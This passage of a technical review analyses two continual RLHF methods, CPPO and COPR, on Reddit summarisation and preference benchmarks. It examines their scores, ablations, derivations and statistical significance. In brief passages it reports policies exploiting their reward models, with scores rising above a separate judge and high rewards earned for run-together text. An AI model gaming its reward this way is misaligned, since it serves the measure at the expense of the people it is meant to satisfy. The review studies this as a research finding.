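Both tasks in CPPO's main experiment are to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, a public dataset where each post has a short summary by its writer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had paid contractors to compare pairs of summaries of these posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Zhang and colleagues divided the comparisons by subject. Task 1 covers r/relationships, a relationship advice forum, with 52,243 training comparisons. Task 2 covers 28 other forums, on subjects like books, travel and cooking, with 40,291. The policy has no access to the task 1 data while it trains on task 2.

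The two tasks are very similar. Stiennon and colleagues trained all their contractors to apply one standard, so a good summary means much the same thing in both. Summarising skill also carries over to new material. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy that had learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries wrote news summaries almost as good as those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on news, and relationship posts differ less from travel posts than Reddit posts do from news articles.

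### Models and measures

The policy is the smallest GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on summaries of relationship posts by the posts' writers, then ran reinforcement learning on each task in turn. Their settings imply 100 rounds of 512 summaries, or 51,200 summaries per task. The reward model is a GPT-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, protected by MAS.

The scores in the results come from a third model, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J trained on the comparisons from both tasks. Its choices match people's on about 76% of test pairs in each task. This report calls it the judge; the paper's term is "reference preference model". A separate judge is needed because a policy can learn to exploit its reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that if they optimised hard enough, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues saw something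 similar when they trained for 100,000 steps, about four times the normal length, and the reward model's scores rose well above the judge's.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.6 in judge score corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring summary about 65% of the time.

The paper also defines two measures of loss. Write $S_i(\pi)$ for a policy's average judge score on the test posts of task $i$, and $R_i(\pi)$ for its average ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the one the post's writer supplied. Then

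$$\mathrm{SFR} = S_1(\pi_1) - S_1(\pi_2), \qquad \mathrm{AT} = R_1(\pi_0) - R_1(\pi_1).$$

SFR, the score forgetting ratio, is a difference despite its name. It equals backward transfer with the sign reversed, so a negative value means the policy got better at task 1 while training on task 2. AT, the alignment tax, is the ROUGE that the supervised model $\pi_0$ loses when it first learns from preferences. Zhang and colleagues count this loss as a kind of forgetting.

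### The main result

The experiment compared CPPO with plain PPO, Iterated RLHF and eight other ways of restraining PPO. The best of the eight was HN-PPO, which uses a second network to generate the policy's weights for each task.

| Method | Task 1, after task 1 | Task 2, after task 2 | SFR | Final score, both tasks | Final ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 1.499 | 1.543 | – | 1.498 | 0.237 |
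| PPO | 2.629 | 2.687 | 0.080 | 2.612 | 0.188 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.629 | 2.732 | 0.061 | 2.666 | 0.200 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.833 | 2.823 | 0.040 | 2.801 | 0.196 |
| HN-PPO | 2.859 | 2.868 | 0.028 | 2.846 | 0.201 |
| CPPO, heuristic | 3.020 | 2.978 | −0.164 | 3.099 | 0.179 |
| CPPO, learned | 3.180 | 3.085 | −0.161 | 3.207 | 0.179 |
| Human summaries | 2.958 | 2.805 | – | 2.903 | – |
| ChatGPT | 3.298 | 3.189 | – | 3.242 | 0.193 |

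The learned version of CPPO finishes 0.595 ahead of PPO and 0.361 ahead of HN-PPO. The paper gives margins of 0.11 to 0.24 for the final scores of the methods built on PPO, so the lead over PPO is much larger than the noise. The gap between the two versions of CPPO is not, and neither are most of the gaps among the other eight methods.

CPPO does worse than PPO on ROUGE, finishing at 0.179 against 0.188. Its alignment tax is lower (0.028 for the learned version, 0.052 for PPO), though both figures have a margin of more than 0.04. Zhang and colleagues say a good model should score high on both ROUGE and the judge, but ROUGE is a weak guide here. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their contractors on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, and on only about 50%, which is chance level, for summaries from a policy trained on human feedback.

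### How much of the lead is memory?

The learned CPPO is already 0.551 ahead of PPO after task 1, when there is no earlier preference task to forget. Its final lead is only slightly larger, at 0.595, which suggests that most of the advantage does not come from reduced forgetting.

The published figures allow a finer division. Relationship posts make up 54% of the test posts. After task 2, the learned CPPO scores $3.180 + 0.161 = 3.341$ on them and PPO scores $2.629 - 0.080 = 2.549$. On the task 2 posts, CPPO's lead is 0.398. Weighting the two gaps by the number of posts gives a total lead of 0.61, close to the reported 0.595, and it splits up as follows:

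- About 0.30 is the lead on relationship posts that CPPO already had after task 1.
- About 0.18 is its lead on the new posts of task 2.
- About 0.13 is the widening of the gap on relationship posts during task 2.

Only the last part could reflect better retention, and PPO's forgetting accounts for just 0.04 of it. The other 0.09 comes from CPPO improving on its earlier level. A policy that forgot nothing would have a forgetting ratio of zero, so an improvement must come from further learning. Most likely, CPPO improved because task 2 trained the same skill further. Training CPPO on relationship posts for twice as long would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

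PPO forgot little. Reinforcement learning on task 1 raised its task 1 score by 1.13 over the supervised model, and training on task 2 then lowered that score by 0.080, about 7% of the gain. Iterated RLHF, which trained on the data from both tasks, still lost 0.061 on task 1. Losing access to the old data therefore accounted for about 0.02 of PPO's forgetting, roughly the size of the error margin on either figure. Keeping the reward model stable mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO against a reward model without MAS, which forgot more, the policy forgot 0.144 instead of 0.080, and its final score was 2.502.

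This mild forgetting fits a toy experiment in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which compared two kinds of update on one-dimensional distributions. Updates computed on the model's own samples, as in reinforcement learning, learned a new peak and kept the old one. Supervised updates either lost the old peak or failed to learn the new one. But the reinforcement learning updates also forgot when the new target was far from the starting point. The two groups of Reddit posts in the CPPO experiment are an example of a nearby target.

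### Steadier training

Iterated RLHF, normally an upper bound, finished below all eight restrained versions of PPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PPO being "not stable enough" in training, where the KL divergence and the critic's errors tended to jump suddenly. During task 2, plain PPO became unstable after about 7,000 steps and its reward stopped rising steadily. Iterated RLHF used the same algorithm, so having all the data didn't prevent the problem. Measuring what CPPO loses by not seeing old data would require a comparison with CPPO retrained on all the data, which the paper doesn't include.

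All eight restrained versions also scored higher than PPO after task 1, with scores from 2.692 to 2.867 against PPO's 2.629, although there was no earlier preference task to protect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to methods such as EWC stopping the policy from changing too much at each gradient step.

The paper's appendix compares CPPO and PPO on three more problems that have no sequence of tasks. In one, a small model searches for the shortest path through a graph and earns more reward the closer it gets. In another, a model writes film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewards positive ones. In the last, a model summarises news articles and the reward is METEOR, a formula that compares its summary with a reference. CPPO's training curves finish above PPO's on all three, and PPO was unstable on the film reviews. The retention penalty in these runs holds the policy near its pre-trained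 starting point, so any benefit comes from regularising a single round of training. None of the rewards comes from human preference data, so CPPO's advantage isn't specific to learning preferences.

The PPO baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Zhang and colleagues used their software library's default PPO settings, with gradient batches of 8 summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on the same dataset and listed more than 20 implementation details, many of which can affect training stability. They generated a million summaries per run, about twenty times as many as Zhang and colleagues used per task, and computed each update from 512. Even so, in two of their four runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policies drifted very far from the supervised model and earned high rewards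 for run-together text. GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Their larger models trained well.

PPO on a very small model is therefore fragile even when run carefully, so a method that stabilizes it is useful. But the benefit may shrink with larger models. Zhang and colleagues report that training was much more stable with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and in that later test CPPO's lead over PPO was smaller than the variation between runs.

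### What the ablations add

The strongest evidence that CPPO does something beyond steadying PPO is its negative forgetting ratio. The eight other methods all steadied PPO to some degree, and all of them still lost a little on task 1, between 0.012 and 0.062. Only CPPO gained. Zhang and colleagues credit the weights, and they tested this by fixing one weight at a time:

| Variant | Task 1, after task 1 | Task 2, after task 2 | SFR |
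|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, heuristic | 3.020 | 2.978 | −0.164 |
| Learning weight $\alpha$ fixed at 1 | 2.837 | 2.745 | −0.031 |
| Retention weight $\beta$ fixed at 1 | 2.476 | 2.520 | 0.051 |
| Retention weight $\beta$ fixed at 0 | 2.012 | 2.436 | 0.142 |
| PPO ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 2.629 | 2.687 | 0.080 |

The retention weights $\beta$ clearly matter. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and $\beta$ left to vary, the policy still beats PPO on both tasks and doesn't forget. Fixing $\beta$ at 0 removes the penalty and leads to the worst forgetting in the table. The learning weights $\alpha$ help only when combined with the weighted penalty. Without the penalty, the policy with uneven $\alpha$ scores 0.617 below plain PPO after task 1, and its training was unstable.

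This supports the design, but it doesn't separate better retention from more stable training. Every change that increased forgetting also lowered the score on task 1, where nothing could be forgotten, and the drop in score was usually larger than the rise in forgetting. Removing the penalty raised the forgetting ratio by 0.306 and cut the task 1 score by 1.008. The table also lacks the variant with both weights fixed at 1, which is PPO with a uniform retention penalty. Including it would show how much the penalty adds to PPO and how much CPPO's weights add beyond that. Zhang and colleagues give only its training curves for task 2, where it was steadier than PPO but learned slowly.

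They also varied CPPO's settings in eleven ways and concluded that the method is insensitive to them. This is true of the forgetting ratio, which stayed between −0.151 and −0.169. The scores varied more, and in three of the eleven variants the task 2 score fell below HN-PPO's 2.868. The default settings gave the best judge score in every comparison, which would bias the results in CPPO's favor if the team chose them using these same scores. They don't report how they tuned the other methods.

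One of these variants is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights drive the gains. Reducing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 should leave the learned weights close to 1. If 20 of the 512 responses belong to a special type, the formula for the learned weights raises their weight to about 1.13 instead of 2.28. The policy should then behave much like PPO with a uniform penalty. Yet the policy scored 3.042 after task 1, only 0.138 below the default and far above PPO. Either the weights differed from the formula's predictions, or their exact size matters little.

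### What human readers thought

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries of 100 Reddit posts. They trained two new policies to write these summaries, one with PPO and one with CPPO, using the largest GPT-2 instead of the smallest. They don't say whether they trained these policies on both tasks in sequence, so the ratings measure the general quality of the summaries, not forgetting.

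| Source of summary | Mean rating | p-value against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.37 | – |
| CPPO | 4.73 | 0.037 |
| ChatGPT | 4.76 | 0.013 |
| Human | 4.90 | 0.001 |

The p-values match an ordinary t-test that treats the ratings for each method as 100 independent samples. In that test, CPPO's advantage over PPO is significant at the usual 5% level, but not after a standard correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 1.7%. CPPO's rating does not differ significantly from ChatGPT's or from that of the human summaries. Zhang and colleagues note that their model still repeated words and sentences, as small models often do.

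The human raters and the judge both preferred CPPO's summaries to PPO's, which is the most important comparison. The raters put the human-written summaries first, but the judge scored them 0.304 below the learned CPPO and 0.339 below ChatGPT. The policy the judge scored was also the smallest GPT-2, which should write worse summaries than the larger one the raters saw.

The judge's ranking could be right. The human summaries in this dataset are what Reddit users typed under their own posts, and Stiennon and colleagues' contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to them 61% of the time. The raters preferred human summaries to CPPO's by only 0.17 points, which is within the noise. But the judge's scores for relationship posts are harder to believe. After task 2 the learned CPPO scores 3.341 on them, above ChatGPT's 3.298, which would make the smallest GPT-2 better than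 ChatGPT at summarising these posts.

Length may be part of the explanation. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained their judge on the same kind of comparisons and didn't report how long CPPO's summaries were.

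The judge can also penalize serious errors too little. In the paper's one worked example, a woman complains that her boyfriend never spends time with her. After task 2, the PPO policy trained without MAS wrote that "the boyfriend has been with his boyfriend for three years", and repeated the claim in its next sentence. The judge gave this summary 1.44 and CPPO's accurate one 1.82. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies that about 41% of people would prefer the garbled summary.

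## How does COPR use earlier policies as constraints?

CPPO is designed for settings where old prompts are no longer available, so it measures its retention penalty on new ones. Continual optimal policy regularization (COPR) instead keeps a small sample of each old preference dataset, along with a record of how probable each stored response should be relative to competing responses. It penalises the policy for drifting from those records.

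Six of CPPO's seven authors also worked on the final version of COPR. The team released the method as COPF in October 2023 and later renamed it COPR. A rewritten version came out in February 2024, and the final one appeared in the 2025 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The core derivation stayed the same throughout, but the team changed the reward, the loss and how the method balances old tasks against new ones.

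### A target without the constant

Under the KL-penalised objective of ordinary RLHF, the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. In a sequence of tasks, the reference policy is the one that finished the previous task. The optimal policy for task $t$ is therefore

$$\pi^*_t(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

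The constant $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ sequences of 50 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum.

COPR avoids the constant by comparing only the responses that people have ranked. Let $\mathcal{Y}^x$ be the ranked responses to prompt $x$. The *sampling distribution* gives each response's share of the probability within that set:

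$$P^*_t(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x) = \frac{\pi^*_t(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}^x}\pi^*_t(y'\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r_t(x,y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}^x}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,\exp(r_t(x,y')/\beta)}.$$

$Z_t(x)$ divides the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If the optimal policy gave one response a probability of 0.0020 and another 0.0004, their shares would be 0.83 and 0.17 for any $Z_t(x)$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the shares either, so an arbitrary zero point, which can distort CPPO's weights, does not affect COPR's targets.

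The policy being trained also has shares, $P_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x)$, computed from its own probabilities in the same way. Training moves these shares toward the target.

Proposition 1 in *COPR* states that the trained policy equals the optimal one on all the responses the optimal policy could give to a prompt if and only if the two have the same shares within every smaller set of two or more of those responses. Equal policies clearly have equal shares. Conversely, if the shares agree within a set, the trained policy's probabilities there are all the same multiple $\gamma$ of the optimal ones. Overlapping sets must have the same $\gamma$, so a single value covers every response, and since both policies' probabilities add up to 1, $\gamma$ must be 1.

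The proposition requires what the team calls sufficient sampling, meaning that training covers all possible responses. A real preference dataset has two ranked responses per prompt, or perhaps a few more. Training on a pair fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. A policy could match the target shares perfectly while giving the two responses described above probabilities of 0.000020 and 0.000004, and the probability it took from them could go to text that nobody has judged.

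### A reward with a ceiling

The target still needs a reward for each response. COPR trains no reward model. It assigns rewards from the ranking by a rule that the team calls the moderate reward function. Number the $J$ responses to a prompt from $j=1$, the worst, to $j=J$, the best. The advantage of response $j$, meaning its reward compared with the average for that prompt, is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(x,y_j) = r_x\cdot\frac{2j-J-1}{J-1}, \qquad r_x\sim\mathrm{Beta}(J-1,\,2).$$

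The fraction rises in equal steps from $-1$ to $1$, so four responses get $-1$, $-\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$ and $1$. The factor $r_x$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once per prompt from a Beta distribution.

*COPR* derives the equal steps from the Bradley-Terry loss. At the start of reward model training, when all scores are near zero, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Response $j$ wins $j-1$ comparisons and loses $J-j$, so the sum of its first updates is proportional to $2j-J-1$. This derivation treats each score as a separate number, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared weights. The 2023 version of *COPR* also notes that the scores stop being linear in rank as training continues. The team still prefers to imitate the early stage, citing a 2023 analysis by Azar and colleagues, which they read as proof that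 a reward model has to underfit its data if the policy is to stay suitably close to its reference.

The Beta distribution rests on another assumption. If the $J$ rewards were independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and the lowest would follow exactly this distribution. Its mean is $\tfrac13$ for a pair and 0.8 for nine responses. (The advantages run from $-r_x$ to $r_x$, which is twice the gap drawn, but this only changes the effective value of $\beta$.)

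The draw doesn't depend on how strongly people preferred a response, so $r_x$ comes from the same distribution for a pair that nearly everyone would rank the same way and a pair that splits opinion. The earlier linear rule gave the two responses in every pair fixed advantages of 0.5 and $-0.5$. The final paper doesn't test the random draw against that simpler rule.

Now take a prompt with two ranked responses, and suppose the previous policy gives the preferred one a share of 0.40 and the other 0.60. Let the advantages be 0.5 and $-0.5$ and let $\beta$ be 0.5, the default in the 2024 version of *COPR*. In this formula $\beta$ works as a temperature: the larger it is, the less the rewards matter. The exponentiated rewards are $e^{1}=2.72$ and $e^{-1}=0.37$, so the target share of the preferred response is

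$$\frac{0.40\times 2.72}{0.40\times 2.72 + 0.60\times 0.37} = \frac{1.09}{1.09+0.22} \approx 0.83.$$

For any pair, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e^{2r_x/\beta}$, whatever those odds were before. Here the odds rise from 0.67 to 4.9, a factor of 7.4. Since $r_x$ can't exceed 1, the factor at this temperature can't exceed $e^4$, or about 55. With a starting share of 0.40, the target share can be at most 0.97.

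In this example, a draw of $r_x$ below about 0.10 gives a target that leaves the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. About 19% of draws for a pair are that small.

How moderate the reward is depends heavily on $\beta$. The team tried four values in 2024 and recommended staying between 0.1 and 1.0.

| $\beta$ | Largest factor on the odds ($r_x = 1$) | Target share in the example ($r_x = 0.5$) |
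|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 485 million | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

At the bottom of the recommended range the ceiling is so high that it hardly limits anything.

COPR is designed to limit the gap between the preferred and rejected responses because DPO does not. DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. *COPR* argues that the preferred response therefore ends up with a probability near 1 and the rejected one near 0. This is preference collapse, in which minority preferences and variety disappear.

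Part of this argument is too strong. The gap can also grow without limit while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster, so the loss doesn't by itself drive the preferred response's probability towards 1. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its gap grows, so a single pass through a dataset stops at a finite gap. The argument is more convincing for experience replay. The 2024 version of *COPR* points out that replay keeps bringing back the same few old pairs and that DPO widens their gap each time. COPR's loss on the example pair falls until the share reaches 0.83 and then rises, however often the pair is replayed.

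### Fitting the target

The final version measures the distance between the policy's shares and the target as an average squared difference of logarithms:

$$J^{\mathrm{fit}}_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}^x|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^x}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x) - \log P^*_t(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x)\big]^2.$$

At the start of training on the example pair, the two logarithms differ from their targets by $-0.73$ and $1.27$. The squares of these differences are 0.54 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The loss reaches zero when the shares are 0.83 and 0.17.

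Earlier versions used the KL divergence between the two sets of shares. The team dropped it because it weights each response by the policy's current share, so a good response with a very small share barely affects the loss. For example, if the preferred response had a share of only 0.01 and a target of 0.83, the squared loss would push its log-odds up about 70 times as hard as the KL divergence would.

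Tiny shares are probably common, because length affects probability here as it can in CPPO. If a response has 20 extra tokens with a typical probability of one half, it is about a million times less likely than the shorter response. The team's objection to the KL divergence may not apply to the earlier experiments, because the four lines of PyTorch code printed in 2024 compute the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula, which weights each response by its target share.

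Neither loss fixes the scale factor $\gamma$ that Proposition 1 needed full sampling to pin down. The team analyses what happens when training covers only some responses. Let $p$ be the total probability that the optimal policy gives to the ranked responses. After a perfect fit of the shares, the trained policy gives them $\gamma p$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\ge\; \gamma p\,\log\gamma + (1-\gamma p)\,\log\frac{1-\gamma p}{1-p}.$$

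The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land on a ranked response with probabilities $\gamma p$ and $p$. It is zero when $\gamma=1$ and grows as $\gamma$ moves away from 1 in either direction. With $p=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.5$ it is about 0.9. The team considers a fall in $\gamma$ the greater danger, since $\gamma p$ can't rise above 1, and calls such a fall the probability reduction problem. They compared two training runs, and the policy learned the preferences less well in the run where $\gamma$ fell far below 1 than in the normal run.

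To counter this, COPR adds a supervised loss on the best-ranked response $y_{\mathrm{best}}$:

$$J_t(\theta) = J^{\mathrm{fit}}_t(\theta) + J^{\mathrm{sft}}_t(\theta), \qquad J^{\mathrm{sft}}_t(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x)\big].$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the response that people liked most. It raises that response's probability, and because the fitting loss holds the probability ratios between responses steady, the other ranked responses should become more probable too. The team also expects the fine-tuning to make the text more fluent.

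The bound gives only weak support for the remedy. It is large when the ranked responses hold most of the probability, but two ordinary answers hold almost none. With $p=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.5$ the bound is 0.008, and for answers of any length $p$ is far smaller. The supervised loss also keeps falling as the probability of the best response approaches 1, which is the tendency that the team criticises in DPO. The fitting loss limits the best response's lead over the other ranked responses, but it does not protect good answers that nobody ranked. Removing the supervised loss made little difference to the average score in the team's ablation, so the method may not depend on it.

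### Turning old targets into constraints

With full access to old data, the team would train the policy to stay close to the optimal policies of all tasks at once, each on its own prompts. Instead, COPR stores a random sample $\mathcal{R}_i$ of each finished task $i$ and imposes a constraint on that sample. While the policy trains on task $t$, it should satisfy, for every earlier task,

$$J_{C_i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{R}_i}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}^x|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^x}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x) - \log P^*_i(y\mid\mathcal{Y}^x)\big]^2 - d_i \;\le\; 0.$$

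The first part is the same fitting loss, computed on stored prompts with the targets from task $i$. The threshold $d_i$ is the value of this loss when task $t$ begins. The constraint therefore requires the policy to be, on average, no further from its old targets than it was at the start of task $t$.

Suppose the sample from task 1 held only the example pair. When task 2 begins, the policy gives the preferred response a share of 0.80, close to the target of 0.83. The average squared difference is 0.015, which becomes the threshold. Partway through task 2, the share has fallen to 0.68 and the average squared difference has risen to about 0.22, so the policy violates the constraint by about 0.2.

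The stored targets describe what the policy should have learned from task $i$, which may differ from what it did learn. Methods like DER++ store the old model's outputs, so they also train the policy to reproduce its old mistakes. COPR's penalty could in principle keep improving the policy on an old task it had only partly learned.

COPR recalculates its thresholds for each task, so they are less strict than they look. If the policy ends task 2 further from the task 1 targets than it began, the threshold for task 3 includes that extra distance. Small increases can therefore accumulate over a long sequence, much as they do under the ordinary KL penalty, even though the stored targets stay fixed.

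To enforce the constraints, the team uses a standard technique from constrained optimisation, Lagrange multipliers. Each old task gets a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and training alternates between lowering the following expression by changing the policy and raising it by changing the weights:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_t(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lambda_i\,J_{C_i}(\theta).$$

The two updates are

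$$\ln\lambda_i \leftarrow \ln\lambda_i + \alpha\,\lambda_i\,J_{C_i}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{\Lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[J_t(\theta) + \sum_i\lambda_i J_{C_i}(\theta)\Big], \qquad \Lambda = 1+\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda_i$ positive, and dividing by $\Lambda$ stops the policy's steps from growing with the weights. When the policy violates a constraint, $J_{C_i}$ is positive and the weight rises. When the policy is closer to its old targets than it needs to be, the weight falls and the new task gets more room.

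With the violation of 0.2 from the example, a multiplier of 1 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the logarithm of the multiplier rises from 0 to $0.1\times 1\times 0.2 = 0.02$. The new multiplier is therefore $e^{0.02}\approx 1.02$.

That step size is only for illustration. The default in 2024 was 0.001, and the team advised against going above 0.01. At the default, the same violation raises the multiplier to 1.0002. If it lasted 400 training steps, roughly the length of the last task in the team's sequence, the multiplier would reach only about 1.09. Much larger violations would raise it more, but with modest ones COPR behaves almost as if the multipliers were fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the team's ablation, in which holding every multiplier at 1 lowered the scores. The starting value of the multipliers, which *COPR* doesn't report, could explain the difference.

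The threshold is a constant, so it drops out of the policy's gradient and affects only whether $\lambda_i$ rises or falls. The penalty therefore pulls the policy towards its old targets even while the policy satisfies the constraint. In practice, COPR is experience replay with fixed targets and an adjustable weight on each old task.

That weighting strongly favours old preferences over new ones. With one old task and a multiplier of 1, $\Lambda$ is 2 and the old and new terms each get half the weight. With nine old tasks, the new task would get a tenth. The team's second task has 14,800 new training examples, and by default the method replays 5% of the 35,200 from the first, or 1,760. If each term averages over its own examples, as the formulas imply, an old example counts about eight times as much as a new one. The 2023 version of *COPR* had no thresholds or multipliers and mixed a 1% sample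 of the old data into the new data, so old preferences had much less weight.

### What COPR has to keep

For each stored prompt, COPR keeps the text of the prompt and its ranked responses, plus one target share per response. It doesn't need to keep the old policies, because the policy from before task $i$ is used only to calculate the targets for task $i$, and those are final once training on that task ends. By the third task in the team's sequence, the stored sample contains about 2,500 prompts. The team calls the extra storage negligible, which is true of the target shares.

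Unlike CPPO, COPR has no critic, has no reward model to protect from forgetting, and generates no text during training. But it can learn only from prompts with ranked responses. To address this limitation, the first version of COPR had an optional scoring component that learned from the ranked data and then ranked other responses. The final version leaves it out.

The stored text matters more than the stored numbers. CPPO uses no old data, whereas *COPR* assumes only that the complete old datasets are unavailable. If a privacy commitment or a licence requires the developer to delete old data, keeping even 5% of it breaches the terms. The 2023 version of *COPR* lists data privacy among its reasons for avoiding full retraining, even though the method kept some of the data.

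COPR can measure forgetting directly on old prompts, which CPPO cannot do, but it only partly protects against forgetting. The guarantee that Luo and colleagues proved depends on how far the policy's behaviour on old prompts has moved across all the text the old policy would have written, whereas COPR constrains only the ratios between stored responses. The supervised loss applies only to the current task, so nothing in the objective stops both responses in an old pair from becoming rare together. A policy could keep the preferred response's share of the pair at 0.83 and still answer the old prompt with neither response.

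The targets also stay fixed after the task that produced them. If people later reverse a ranking, training on the old target keeps moving the policy back towards the outdated preference until the developer removes the pair from the stored sample.

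## What did the COPR benchmarks show?

CPPO's original experiment used two very similar summarisation tasks. For COPR, largely the same team built two longer benchmarks and ran COPR, CPPO and about ten other methods on them.

### The two benchmarks

TIL-HF is a task-incremental sequence in which a Llama-7B policy learns to answer questions from HH-RLHF, then to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, and then to write positive endings for film reviews from IMDB. The training sets have 35,200, 14,800 and 24,900 examples, and each test set has 1,000 prompts. A different model scores each task. SteamSHP, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Stanford, scores the answers, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J reward model scores the summaries, and a small sentiment classifier scores the reviews. All scores lie between 0 and 1, but the three scales are unrelated, so a gain of 0.02 in the average could mean a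 large improvement on one task or a trivial one on another.

DIL-HF is a domain-incremental sequence that draws on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 385,000 comparisons between answers to questions in 18 subject areas. According to the 2023 version of *COPR*, to make the shift between stages large, the team trained 18 reward models, one per area, and tested each on all 18. They then sorted the areas into three groups of six so that a reward model from one group lost a lot of accuracy on the others. Anthropology is in the first group, and legal advice and baking are in the third.

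SteamSHP evaluates all three groups, and it had already trained on the rankings from all 18 areas and from HH-RLHF. SteamSHP and the policies therefore learned from the same datasets for four of the six tasks. Its evaluations are a reasonable check on whether a policy learned those preferences, but weaker evidence that other people would like the answers.

The shift on DIL-HF seems to have been mild for the policies, though it may not have been for the reward models. Supervised fine-tuning on the three groups in order finished at 0.832, only 0.013 below supervised training on all the data at once. In another experiment in the 2023 version, the team withheld the human rankings for one later group and had COPR's scoring component, trained on earlier data, rank the responses instead. The final average was 0.902, against 0.897 with all the human rankings. If a policy can do well on a new group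 without new human rankings, the preferences in that group can't differ much from the old ones.

### Scores and spreads

The table groups the main methods by how much old data they use in later stages. RRHF trains the policy to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one, and its ranking loss falls to zero once the order is right.

| Old data used | Method | TIL-HF average | TIL-HF backward transfer | DIL-HF average | DIL-HF backward transfer |
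|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supervised, in order | 0.720 ± 0.004 | −0.043 | 0.832 ± 0.006 | −0.022 |
| None | Supervised with EWC | 0.736 ± 0.006 | −0.013 | – | – |
| None | CPPO, learned weights | 0.742 ± 0.025 | −0.031 | 0.890 ± 0.042 | −0.013 |
| Stored sample | RRHF with replay | 0.725 ± 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.849 ± 0.015 | −0.037 |
| Stored sample | DPO with replay | 0.758 ± 0.009 | −0.024 | 0.858 ± 0.022 | −0.021 |
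| Stored sample | COPR | 0.778 ± 0.005 | −0.019 | 0.877 ± 0.010 | −0.001 |
| All | Supervised, all tasks together | 0.749* | – | 0.845 ± 0.015 | −0.006 |
| All | Iterated RLHF | 0.786* | – | 0.879 ± 0.049 | −0.0004 |

The starred values are plain averages of the three task scores, because *COPR* prints no average for those rows. The same calculation for supervised training in order gives 0.708, but *COPR* prints 0.720, so at least one figure in that row is wrong.

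The replay baselines store 5% of each old dataset. The final paper doesn't give COPR's buffer size. If COPR kept the 5% default from the paper's 2024 version, it had the same access to old data as DPO.

On TIL-HF, COPR leads DPO with replay by 0.020 and CPPO by 0.036. The paper doesn't define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations over three runs, the number used in the 2024 version's robustness tests, a t-test allowing for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the lead over DPO. The lead over CPPO is larger but less certain, with a p-value of about 0.13, because CPPO's runs varied so much. Iterated RLHF varied even more, with spreads of 0.043 to 0.074 on individual tasks, so its 0.008 lead over COPR is uninformative.

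The leading methods are even harder to tell apart on DIL-HF. CPPO is 0.013 ahead of COPR, with a spread of 0.042. COPR is 0.019 ahead of DPO, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that difference.

The team also writes that every method that learned from preferences beat the supervised methods on TIL-HF. But in the published scores, RRHF finished below supervised training with EWC, and CPPO scored about the same as supervised training with DER++ (0.742 against 0.743).

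### Unequal access to old data

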